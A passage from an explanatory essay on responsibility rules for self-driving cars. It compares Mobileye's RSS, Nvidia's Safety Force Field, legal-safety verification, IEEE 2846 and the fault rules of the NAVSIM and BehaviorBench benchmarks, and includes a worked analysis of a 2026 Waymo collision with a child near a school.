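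This is a good reason for caution about steering into somebody who was not in danger. But that caution also means a vehicle is not allowed to swerve into a parked car to spare a child, even if the car is almost certainly empty. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes the related objection that RSS can hold a vehicle responsible for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped other road users. The paper proposes measuring how much each road user's action reduces the options open to others, with the proper response as the baseline. A departure from that baseline could then count as either courteous or assertive.

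Shashua's reason does not apply to braking harder when a collision is unavoidable. Braking harder puts nobody new at risk, and the baby in the back seat is better off with a slower impact. A duty to brake would not invalidate the proof either, because following drivers must already allow for the car ahead braking at 8 m/s². Mobileye could require a vehicle that cannot avoid a collision to brake as hard as its limit permits without changing the rest of RSS.

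The other reason is traffic. At the 2018 conference, Shashua showed a stretch of road in Jerusalem where a lane merges into a larger road and ends, while drivers already on the larger road try to cross the other way. A timid car would get stuck there and hold up everyone behind it. The Register quoted him as saying that no city would accept automated cars "if they create traffic jams". A duty to guard in advance against every mistake another driver might make would make a car timid enough to cause them.

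That is a case against unlimited caution, but much less caution could still help. In the hard-braking example, a gap of 45.4 m instead of 40.4 m would have let the rear car stop at the minimum braking rate. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which describes a planner built on RSS, cites a "human error-tolerant" strategy in which automated vehicles keep an extra gap and prepare to brake moderately in case a human driver makes a mistake. It also warns that RSS+, another extension meant to deal with dangerous situations, could make vehicles too conservative. The Jerusalem junction does not establish how much extra caution traffic can absorb, which has to be measured.

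### The rule in software

Intel released an open-source library that checks a vehicle's situation against RSS, and the Chinese technology company Baidu built an open-source version of RSS into its driving platform in 2019. According to *ad-rss-lib Realization*, Intel's library does not implement Definitions 11 to 13. It has no naive prediction and no map of the free space around the vehicle, so it cannot check whether a swerve would end in a ditch or against a wall. It only restricts movement in the dangerous direction and leaves any escape to the planner, which may brake harder or change lanes within those restrictions.

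The engineers acknowledge that, at a junction, the library does not force a vehicle with priority to brake for one that ignores RSS, and that it cannot handle such improper behaviour. Intel's *Handling of road boundaries* describes a partial remedy, in which the software treats the edges of the road as virtual objects and keeps the vehicle a safe distance from them. This stops the vehicle from leaving the road but does not find it an escape route.

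Anyone who tests RSS with the library as Intel describes it therefore leaves out the fifth rule. The results cannot show whether that rule works, even if they include a crash it should have prevented.

*Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, also studies swerving within RSS, but for a different purpose. It replaces RSS's crude model of how a car moves with a more realistic one that accounts for steering. It then shows that a vehicle that can count on swerving into the next lane, as an alternative to braking, can safely follow the car ahead more closely than RSS would otherwise allow. That may be good for traffic, but the vehicle then relies on its ability to swerve to make the shorter gap safe, whereas the fifth rule keeps that ability in reserve for when somebody else breaks the rules.

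### How far the rule answers the charge

Under the fifth rule, a vehicle that could prevent a collision with a legal manoeuvre bears responsibility if it doesn't, even if it had right of way. This refutes the crudest version of The Register's complaint, because in such cases the vehicle can avoid blame only by avoiding the crash. Mobileye had already accepted that its rules could assign more blame to a vehicle with right of way than most people would, because it held that RSS should never clear an automated vehicle that people would blame.

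The answer is weaker for a collision that the vehicle could have prevented only by slowing down before there was any danger, and it fails for one that the vehicle could have made less severe. On another page about RSS, Mobileye explains the fifth rule by saying that "ultimately, the goal is to prevent collisions", but the rule serves that goal only in the last few seconds before a crash, not throughout the drive.

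In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye proposed using RSS in cars with human drivers, to brake gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe instead of sharply when a crash is imminent. This makes the braking smoother, but it still doesn't begin until the gap is unsafe.

A larger change came in 2024. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had rejected statistical guarantees as unworkable. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), they began by asking how safe is safe enough, and treated the frequency of accidents or harm, compared with human driving, as one key benchmark. According to AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the accompanying paper requires a self-driving system to be statistically no more dangerous than human drivers and to take no unreasonable risks, with the provider disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. A fleet that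 followed every RSS rule could still fail the first requirement if other people's mistakes kept causing crashes.

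## What the vehicle may assume about braking, pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS lets a vehicle make reasonable assumptions about other road users, such as a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. If the vehicle crashes because one of these assumptions was false, it may still have made the proper response, in which case RSS holds somebody else responsible, or nobody. Whoever chooses the assumptions therefore decides in advance who will be responsible for many collisions.

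### One crash, two verdicts

In the two-car example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car assumes the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s². Only that limit changes in the table.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Front car's stopping distance | Safe distance for the rear car |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 32.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20.0 m | 45.4 m |
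| No limit | 0 m | 65.4 m |

Suppose the cars are cruising 42 m apart when the front car brakes at 9 m/s². The rear car speeds up a little, as the example allows, and starts to brake half a second later. It can brake at only 4 m/s² and has no room to swerve, so the fifth rule requires nothing more of it. It hits the front car at about 3 m/s.

For the same driving by both cars, the limit assumed for the front car's braking determines which car is responsible. If the limit is 8 m/s², the gap was safe and the front car is responsible because it braked too hard. If the limit is 10 m/s², the rear car is responsible because it was already following too closely and should have been braking before the front car did.

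The limit also affects which crashes a vehicle must prevent, because the fifth rule counts only escapes that stay within it. In the earlier example of a car stalled across a junction, the oncoming vehicle had to stop if the stalled car was at least 38 m away, given a limit of 8 m/s². That distance would be 32 m with a limit of 10 m/s² and 47 m with a limit of 6 m/s². A regulator who lowered the limit to let cars follow each other more closely would also excuse them from preventing some crashes they could have avoided by braking harder.

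Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of limits as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high limit is rarely exceeded, but it makes vehicles extremely defensive. With no limit, a vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. The researchers want regulators to set the limits, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

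There is good reason not to let carmakers set the braking limit. It binds both drivers, so a company that chose its own limit would be setting duties for other drivers who had never heard of it. The company would also benefit from a low figure, which allows brisk driving and shifts responsibility to the driver in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would let the values vary with the road conditions and the type of vehicle, since a robotic car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. The value for the rear car's braking could matter more than the limit on the front car. If the rear car in the example can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², its safe distance falls from 40.4 m to 22.0 m. But it must then be able to brake that hard on whatever surface it is driving on.

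### Hills, ice and tyres

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined whether a vehicle can know the numbers that RSS needs. Weast worked at Intel, which paid for the research as part of a project to validate and improve RSS. They confirmed the safe-distance formula for common situations and then worked through the physics behind it.

A car can brake only as hard as its tyres can grip. On a level road its deceleration cannot exceed $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². On a downhill slope the car presses on the road less firmly and gravity pulls it forward, so at an angle $\theta$ the most it can manage is

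$$a = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry tarmac, a 10% downhill slope reduces the available braking from about 7.8 to 6.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.1, as on ice, the same slope reduces it from about 1 m/s² to zero, and the car slides until the road levels out. Bends also reduce the available braking, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car.

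The rear car also has little information about how hard the car in front can brake. Koopman and colleagues point out that better brakes, different tyres, low tyre pressure and even a driver's strong leg can all shorten a car's stopping distance. Most vehicles cannot brake at more than about 1 g, but some on public roads probably can. Regulators could force carmakers to cap braking at the assumed limit, but a car with capped brakes would take longer to stop for an emergency ahead.

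The rear car's own braking is also uncertain, because its brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Grip may also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road. In snow, the front car may brake hard in a cleared wheel track while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated that if both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph), with the front car on a good surface and the rear car on ice, the safe distance is more than half a kilometre. They also imagine a steep valley with ice at the bottom, where even a large gap may not be enough because the front car slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides back into the car behind. This does happen on icy hills, but a vehicle that allowed for it on a warm summer day would be useless.

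Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. That works if the rear vehicle brakes less sharply than the front one, as the original proof assumes. But suppose a car with a guaranteed 8 m/s² of braking follows a laden lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², both at 20 m/s. The car needs 37.8 m to stop and the lorry needs 50 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. However, the lorry starts to slow down first, and the car gains 1.9 m on it during the half-second response time and the three-quarters of a second that follow. A car following at one metre would hit the lorry well before either stopped. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for these cases and require the larger of the two distances.

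Uncertainty about the road is harder to deal with. Koopman and colleagues did not want to put probabilities into the formula, because the result would no longer be a proof. They also objected to picking a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, which they said "simply buries the problem". They proposed dividing the conditions in which a vehicle operates into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, each with its own braking limits and safe distances. The vehicle estimates which region it is in and switches between them, for instance before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather.

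The proof then holds within each region, but the vehicle may pick the wrong one. This makes the uncertainty clearer than a single set of numbers would, and it allows short gaps when the road is good. However, a vehicle can follow every rule for a dry road and still crash because the road was wet. Somebody then has to decide whether the vehicle should have detected the wet road, and the safe-distance formula does not help with that.

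### Pedestrians in plain view

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same framework to pedestrians, with different parameter values and with rules about who has priority. On a typical residential street, vehicles must yield to pedestrians. On some other roads with a pavement, the vehicle has priority and may assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run out. At a crossing with traffic lights, the lights determine priority. As at junctions, a vehicle with priority still may not hit someone it has room to stop for.

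The first example is a person standing on a residential road, who might set off in any direction. The vehicle may assume that she accelerates at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, which takes her at most 50 cm. It must therefore be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around her, by stopping if necessary. If its path clears the circle, with some allowance for its own steering, it does not have to slow down.

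The circle describes how the pedestrian should behave when a car is close, but it is a poor prediction of what she will do. If she sets off and keeps walking, she will leave it in under a second.

In another example, a pedestrian stands at a zebra crossing where the light is red for her and green for an approaching vehicle. The vehicle may assume she will stay on the pavement. It must brake if she steps out while it is still a safe distance away, but if she steps out later and it hits her, it is not responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the vehicle can drive at normal speed, "without worrying about the pedestrian".

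For a vehicle at 30 mph with the response time and brakes of the earlier examples, the safe distance is about 33 m. The fifth rule also requires the vehicle to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out closer than that if it can, and braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 20 m. If the pedestrian steps out closer than 20 m and the vehicle cannot swerve clear, RSS does not hold it responsible. At 20 mph it could have stopped in 11 m, so slowing down beforehand would have avoided hitting anyone who stepped out between 11 and 20 m ahead. The example does not require this, and it does not distinguish between an adult waiting for the light and a small child.

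The rule is still sensible for most crossings. In a busy city someone is nearly always standing at the kerb, and a green light would mean little if every vehicle had to slow down for them. The rule is a problem in the minority of cases where a careful driver would see that a particular person might not wait.

The last example is a person running along a residential road at 10 km/h. She cannot stop or turn at once, so the places she might reach form a triangle in front of her, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate to be roughly 15 m long. A car must not cross her path within that distance. If it crosses further away and she runs into it, she is responsible, even though pedestrians have priority on such a road.

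The paper does not explain why the distance for the runner is 15 m, when the calculation that gives 50 cm for the standing pedestrian gives only about 5 m for her. A car that cut across 8 m in front of her would be to blame under the 15 m figure but not under the 5 m one.

### People and vehicles that the vehicle cannot see

The fourth maxim requires a vehicle to be careful where it cannot see far. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the familiar excuse "but I couldn't see him" and the usual reply that the driver should have been more careful. They try to define how careful the driver should have been.

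RSS lets a vehicle rule out some possibilities about hidden road users as unreasonable, but the vehicle must plan for the worst remaining possibility. If it had to assume that every hidden spot contained another vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, it could never turn out of a side road past a building, because a fast enough car could always be coming from behind the wall. Once a hidden road user comes into view, the ordinary rules apply.

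The vehicle may assume that hidden road users are not travelling at excessive speed. The maximum speed it assumes is set in advance and, like the assumed braking, determines who is responsible for a collision. Suppose a car edges out of a side road and can see 70 m along the main road. On the assumptions of the running example, a car on the main road needs 65 m to stop from 20 m/s and 97 m from 25 m/s. If the assumed maximum for hidden traffic is 20 m/s, the side-road car can pull out, and a driver who arrives at 25 m/s and hits it is responsible. If the assumed maximum is 25 m/s, pulling out is a dangerous cut-in, and the side-road car is responsible.

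RSS also limits how fast the vehicle must assume a hidden road user is moving sideways. A vehicle passing a parked bus need not slow down much, since it can assume that no car is swinging out from in front of the bus. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a single sentence to extend this to a child behind a parked car, writing that the vehicle can assume the hidden pedestrian "will not perform a cut-in".

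Under this rule, the driver in the Scottish case could have assumed that nobody behind the school minibus would run into the road, so he would have had no duty to slow down and would not be responsible under RSS. The courts found him negligent because he ought to have allowed for a child running out. By Shashua's own test, such a disagreement between RSS and common sense counts against the model.

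Mobileye can reply that the assumed speeds can vary with the place, who has priority, and other features of the scene, so a regulator could set a stricter value beside a school bus. But someone would have to write that rule, and the paper's only statement about hidden pedestrians supports a more lenient assumption.

A vehicle may also assume that the car ahead is behaving properly towards whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, a vehicle on a motorway would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car that might be hidden just beyond the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate this distance at 45 m for a car travelling at 30 m/s with strong brakes, and observe that people commonly drive much closer. The vehicle may therefore infer from the high speed of the car ahead that the road beyond it is clear.

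In the running example, this assumption shortens the required gap by 25 m, from 65.4 m to 40.4 m. It fails in the three-car case from the previous section, where the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary one. If we ignore the length of the swerving car, a vehicle 40.4 m back could stop in time by braking at 8 m/s², and the fifth rule would require it to. If the road surface allowed braking at only 4 m/s² and the next lane was full, the vehicle would hit the stationary car at about 14 m/s, or 32 mph.

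Under RSS, the vehicle is not to blame because it was entitled to its assumption about the car ahead, so nobody is clearly responsible. But Ontario's insurers would put all of the fault on the vehicle.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still claim that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules, including those about hidden road users. Their proof is another induction, this time on distance. Two road users ten centimetres apart can see each other. If two road users further apart cannot see each other, a third must be between them, and it responds properly to both.

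This works for a line of cars, but a building or a fence cannot make a proper response, and the paper's first example of a blocked view is a building. In such cases, the no-collision result depends on hidden drivers keeping to the assumed speeds. For pedestrians, it depends on children not running out from behind cars.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The collision is a useful test of the RSS rule because it closely resembles the case of the child behind the parked car. The discussion below does not depend on how Waymo's own software makes decisions.

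According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph with nobody on board. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reported that the fire department checked and released her.

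Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the impact speed as under 6 mph. Waymo also stated that, according to its model of human drivers, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the car had less than a fifth as much energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph. If the model is right, the quick braking spared her a much worse injury.

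However, the comparison puts the imaginary human driver at the same place and speed as the car. It therefore tests only how the car reacted once the girl appeared, not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing a queue of cars outside a school.

A short calculation gives a rough answer to that. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from a speed $v_0$ will, after a distance $d$, be travelling at a speed $v$, where

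$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad.$$

With a starting speed of 17 mph and an impact speed of 6 mph, $2ad$ is 17² − 6², or 253 mph². A car that began braking at the same point, and just as hard, would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling below √253, or about 15.9 mph.

| Speed when braking began | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the speed limit) | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
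| 17 mph (the actual speed) | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | under 2 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops with 11% of the distance to spare |

Driving just over 1 mph slower would have been enough, but the margin at 15 mph is small. If the car braked at 8 m/s², 11% of the distance is about 35 cm.

The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, and it relies on two approximate speeds from Waymo. If the car was travelling at 16.5 mph, the threshold would drop to about 15.4 mph. Two other simplifications make the outcome for a slower car look worse than it would have been. A slower car would have travelled less distance while reacting, so it would have begun to brake further from the girl. It would also have reached her path later, and she was already nearly across, since she came from the car's left and its right-hand side hit her.

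The speed of 15 mph is the limit in a neighbouring zone. NTSB places the collision about 40 feet north of the end of that zone, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. The car was driving north, so it could have left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 mph. The preliminary report gives no sign that it was speeding. The top row of the table suggests that the girl benefited greatly from the car travelling well below the 25 mph limit. Had it stayed at 15 mph for another 40 feet, it would probably not have touched her.

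An RSS vehicle in its place could have assumed that no pedestrian would run out from behind the SUV. It would have had to brake once she appeared, but unless it could have swerved clear, no legal manoeuvre would have prevented the collision, so it would not have been responsible. It would also not have been responsible at 25 mph, when it would have hit her at 19 mph or more, because responsibility under the rule on hidden pedestrians does not depend on whether the vehicle slowed down before anyone came into view.

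The verdict could be different if 24th Street counts as a residential street where pedestrians have priority, because a regulator might then require vehicles to allow for hidden pedestrians moving at a running pace. The paper's remark about the hidden child makes no exception for such streets, but the paper's general definition would permit one.

Koopman and colleagues considered almost this situation in 2019. They accepted that a vehicle cannot treat every parked car as hiding a child about to jump out, because the result would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". They proposed that the expected risk should vary. It would be low in the middle of the night, higher with children nearby, and very high after a ball rolled into the street, when the vehicle should slow to a crawl. They also suggested that a new system might begin at less than 20 km/h (12 mph) in many settings, because a vehicle can stop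 quickly from that speed and seldom kills a pedestrian it hits. By the arithmetic above, a car at 12 mph would have stopped in under 60% of the distance available.

How much such caution delays traffic depends on how widely it applies. Driving 100 m at 15 mph instead of 17 mph takes less than two seconds longer, a trivial delay outside a school at drop-off time. Driving at 15 mph instead of 25 mph adds six seconds for every 100 m, or a minute per kilometre. If vehicles had to do that beside every row of parked cars in a city, Mobileye's worry about blocked traffic would be justified. A rule confined to places where children are visibly present would avoid most of that delay, but the vehicle would have to recognise such places reliably.

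The federal investigation is about this kind of caution in the seconds before the girl came into view. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened it on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It planned to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limits.

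NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and detect children and groups of children. The public copy of the company's reply leaves the answers blank. NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined the probable cause when it issued its preliminary report in March.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, into whether Waymo had properly fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the Santa Monica investigation separately and reported no outcome for it.

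## Other rules and scores that count only at-fault collisions

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a safety model called the Safety Force Field. About a week later, Mobileye complained in *Innovation Requires Originality* that reading Nvidia's paper felt like "looking in the mirror". It added that Nvidia had approached it about a collaboration in 2018 and then withdrawn. Nvidia's paper cites a 2017 Nvidia document for the mathematics, so it isn't obvious who had the idea first.

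The two companies' rules do resemble each other. Both companies promise that a vehicle that follows their rules will not cause a collision, and both prove that nobody would crash if everyone followed them. University researchers have built similar guarantees on traffic law, and the most widely used scores for planners that learn to drive also leave out collisions that were somebody else's fault. These schemes differ considerably in what they require of a vehicle when another road user misbehaves.

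### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the single principle that every road user should begin a "safety procedure" before it is too late. For a car, the procedure is usually to brake firmly to a stop while following the road.

The software works out when it would be too late by calculating the stretch of road that each vehicle might occupy at each moment if it started braking now. The stretch runs from where the vehicle would be if it braked as hard as it physically could to where it would be if it braked only as hard as the safety procedure demands. Nistér and colleagues call everything between these limits the vehicle's claimed set. Before two claimed sets overlap, both vehicles must carry out their safety procedures or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well.

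Suppose two cars approach each other at 20 m/s, and the safety procedure requires braking at 4 m/s². Each needs 50 m to stop, so both must start braking when they are 100 m apart. If one car follows the other instead, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the claimed sets touch when the gap is 25 m. Only the rear car then has to brake, because braking by the front car would not help. RSS requires 40.4 m in the same situation because its formula includes a response time. The Safety Force Field leaves that out and relies on each developer to make the vehicle start braking early enough to offset its own delays.

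The proof works because a claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure. If everyone starts the procedure in time, no claimed sets come to overlap, and vehicles whose claimed sets never overlap cannot collide. If somebody else breaks the rule, the proof guarantees only that a vehicle following it did not add to the danger. Nistér and colleagues describe the rule as the minimum that prevents collisions when everyone follows it, and accept that it would be reasonable to ask for more because some drivers are irresponsible.

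When others misbehave, the Safety Force Field is stricter than RSS about braking. It ignores right of way: "A collision risk is a collision risk no matter who is right". In one example, a pedestrian steps out against a red light so late that a collision is inevitable, and the vehicle must still brake. RSS does not require braking from a vehicle that cannot avoid the collision, such as the one behind the slow car that cut in on the motorway.

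The Safety Force Field is more lenient than RSS about swerving, which it allows but never requires. Nistér and colleagues argue that a swerve might not work and could endanger other people in ways that are hard to predict. In the earlier three-car example, RSS required a swerve if the next lane was free. Under the Safety Force Field, a vehicle that brakes in its lane and hits the stationary car has still complied with the rule.

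A vehicle that drives into a junction and stops there, blocking everyone else, also complies with Nvidia's Safety Force Field, because standing still is always allowed. The Safety Force Field does not cover the duty to give way, which Nvidia sensibly handles in separate software so that a misread sign or traffic light cannot switch off the basic protection against collisions.

How cautiously the vehicle drives around pedestrians depends largely on the developer. The theory still works if the developer assumes that an inattentive pedestrian may run in any direction as fast as possible, which makes the vehicle drive conservatively. The software also allows for unseen road users behind parked cars and blind corners, wherever they could "reasonably be expected". A vehicle set up this way would have slowed for a child who might be hidden behind the SUV in Santa Monica, though how much would depend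 on what the developer considered reasonable.

### Legal safety

Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich based its guarantee on traffic law. Rizaldi and Althoff translated part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, into logic that a computer could check. They reasoned that a vehicle proven to always obey the traffic rules "cannot be held responsible in a collision".

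The group later called its goal legal safety. According to *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a vehicle is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes how a vehicle can check its own plans as it drives. An ordinary planner proposes a path, assuming that other road users will do what is most likely. The verification software then calculates every place those road users could legally reach and finds the last point on the path from which the vehicle could still avoid all of those places. From that point, it plans an emergency manoeuvre, braking or changing lanes, that ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely.

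The vehicle may follow the proposed path only if the software finds such a manoeuvre. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre from its previous plan. Since the vehicle starts at a standstill and always has a verified plan in reserve, it stays safe by induction as long as others drive legally. Pek and Althoff tested the system on a BMW, and in some trials they generated steering and acceleration commands at random. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving decisions made by a large language model.

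In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe software that assumes, among other things, that other drivers stop accelerating at a set speed, do not reverse along a lane, and do not move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software stops assuming that the driver will obey it. For example, once a car has crossed into the oncoming lane, the self-driving vehicle has to plan for everything that car might do there.

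This goes further than RSS, which predicts that a misbehaving driver will carry on as before. However, the software reacts only once the misbehaviour has begun, when it may be too late to avoid a collision. Pek and Althoff write that if another driver cuts the vehicle off and causes a collision, the vehicle "would not be accountable". They count it as an advantage that the developer could then show that someone else had broken the traffic rules. Unless the vehicle is changing lanes, the emergency manoeuvre also ignores traffic behind the vehicle, because following drivers must keep a safe distance. A vehicle that brakes hard in front of a tailgater is therefore still legally safe.

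The guarantee also depends on physical limits that traffic law does not set. Pek and colleagues assumed in their two demonstrations that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a person would take 4.6 seconds to reach 10 km/h, a gentle running pace. A child who broke into a run would soon leave the area the software had predicted, and the proof would no longer apply.

A developer can choose a less optimistic limit. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, also add imaginary vehicles and pedestrians wherever the sensors' view is blocked, and they let the developer decide how strictly to assume others obey the rules. They argue that most methods based on probabilities provide no guarantee, and that a guarantee based on legal assumptions is better than none. That is a fair defence, but because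 developers choose the assumptions, two vehicles can both be legally safe and drive past the same school at very different speeds.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, "which may not prove true in reality". Their own assumption that others drive legally may not prove true either. They argue more convincingly that authorities can inspect their stated assumptions and a vehicle can check them while driving.

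Avoiding blame is the stated aim of Park, Andert and Shrivastava, in *Blame-Free Motion Planning in Hybrid Traffic*. They consider it "very valuable to manufacturers" that accept liability for crashes, as Mercedes-Benz announced in March 2022 that it would. They begin with two tests adapted from US negligence law. A vehicle in an unavoidable collision is free of blame if it did not cause the collision and was not negligent. It counts as the cause if it lacked the right of way, and as negligent if it had some warning and could have reacted. But the last step of their derivation drops the negligence test without an argument, leaving

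$$\text{blame-free} \leftrightarrow \text{safe} \lor (\text{crash} \land \text{right of way}).$$

Under this formula, a vehicle with right of way that detected the danger and did nothing would be free of blame. Park and colleagues' planner does more than the formula requires, because it changes its plan when it senses that another vehicle may come too close. They tested it in simulation among human drivers programmed to drive unsafely. Collisions fell steadily as more vehicles used the planner, but reached zero only when all of them did.

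### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions behind models such as these. The official summary (IEEE, 2022) describes it as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of safety-related models must consider. IEEE's slides, *Overview of P2846* (2022), use the example of whether a vehicle should allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience suggests is reasonably foreseeable.

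The standard covers what a model must take into account and how to check that it has done so. The model, which could be RSS, the Safety Force Field or something else, determines how the vehicle should respond when somebody misbehaves. The standard does not guarantee that a vehicle will avoid collisions, or even that it will avoid blame.

Even so, planning for "reasonably foreseeable" behavior could require more caution than planning only for legal behavior. Drivers speed every day, so speeding is foreseeable even though it is illegal. A child running out near a school is also foreseeable, whoever would be at fault in a collision.

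Developers still need values for the assumptions. A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, suggests ways to choose them, update them as a scene changes, and check them against the performance the developer wants, according to the abstract posted by Nimonik, a standards seller. This should make the choices easier to inspect. But the guide is a recommended practice, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the limits.

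### Why benchmarks excuse some collisions

Many newer planners are neural networks that learn from recorded driving or by trial and error in a simulator. Proving anything about such a network is difficult, so researchers test it on a benchmark, a standard set of traffic situations with a formula for scoring the results.

Two of the best known are nuPlan and NAVSIM. The first contains 1,282 hours of driving from four cities, along with a simulator in which a planner takes over one of the recorded cars. The second, introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024), draws on 120 hours of the same recordings. The planner receives real sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds, which the software then simulates and scores:

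$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for "no at-fault collisions" and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. The terms in the fraction measure progress along the route, keeping a safe time margin from a collision, and comfort. All the terms range from 0 to 1. An at-fault collision with another road user sets $NC$ to 0, which makes the whole score 0. Hitting a static object sets $NC$ to 0.5. A collision that is not the vehicle's fault leaves $NC$ at 1.

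Suppose a planner makes 80% of the possible progress and has full marks for everything else.

| What happens | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No collision | 92 |
| Another car runs into the vehicle from behind, and no other term changes | 92 |
| The vehicle hits a static object | At most 46 |
| The vehicle hits another road user and is at fault | 0 |

The second row has a good justification. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, other road users in NAVSIM follow their recorded movements, whatever the vehicle does. Suppose the original driver was travelling at a steady 10 m/s with another car following 10 m behind. If the planner brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the recorded car keeps its speed and hits the planner's vehicle after 3.2 seconds, whereas a real driver would almost certainly have braked.

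If collisions like this counted, a planner could score zero for slowing down outside a school. The filter therefore protects careful planners as well as careless ones. The NAVSIM paper describes it as ignoring certain collisions that are not the vehicle's fault "in the non-reactive environment".

But the filter also removes collisions that could happen in real traffic. The designers acknowledge that NAVSIM, like nuPlan's own score, doesn't count being hit from behind as the vehicle's fault, so ignoring what is behind it does little to lower a planner's score. A planner that used only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, while two that used cameras all round the car scored 83.4 and 84.0. The designers suspect the scores are this close partly because of how the benchmark defines fault, although they did not test this by changing the definition. They hope to improve the fault rules.

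*ReactDrive* (2026) and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) still reported the at-fault term in November 2026. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* also reports, on another dataset, how often a planned path hits another road user, regardless of fault. Researchers could report both figures for NAVSIM, though some of the extra collisions would happen because the other traffic cannot react.

### How a 2026 benchmark decides who is at fault

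*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the BehaviorBench benchmark and set out its fault rules, which follow nuPlan's. The software assigns fault based on how the two road users are positioned and moving when they touch.

A vehicle moving at less than 0.1 m/s counts as stationary and is not at fault. A moving vehicle is at fault if it hits a stationary one, or if it closes in on one ahead of it at more than 0.5 m/s. If the contact comes from behind or from the side, the vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes, meaning it overlapped at least two lanes and was drifting sideways. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is the vehicle's fault.

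RSS, by contrast, considers what each driver did beforehand and whether the vehicle could have escaped. The two can therefore reach opposite verdicts.

| Collision | BehaviorBench | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle cuts in recklessly and stops, and the car behind hits it | Not at fault | Responsible |
| A car drifts into the side of the vehicle, which could safely have braked to avoid it | Not at fault | Responsible |
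| A slow car cuts in, and the vehicle hits it because it has no way to escape | At fault | Not responsible |
| A child runs out from behind a parked car, too close for the vehicle to avoid her | At fault | Not responsible |

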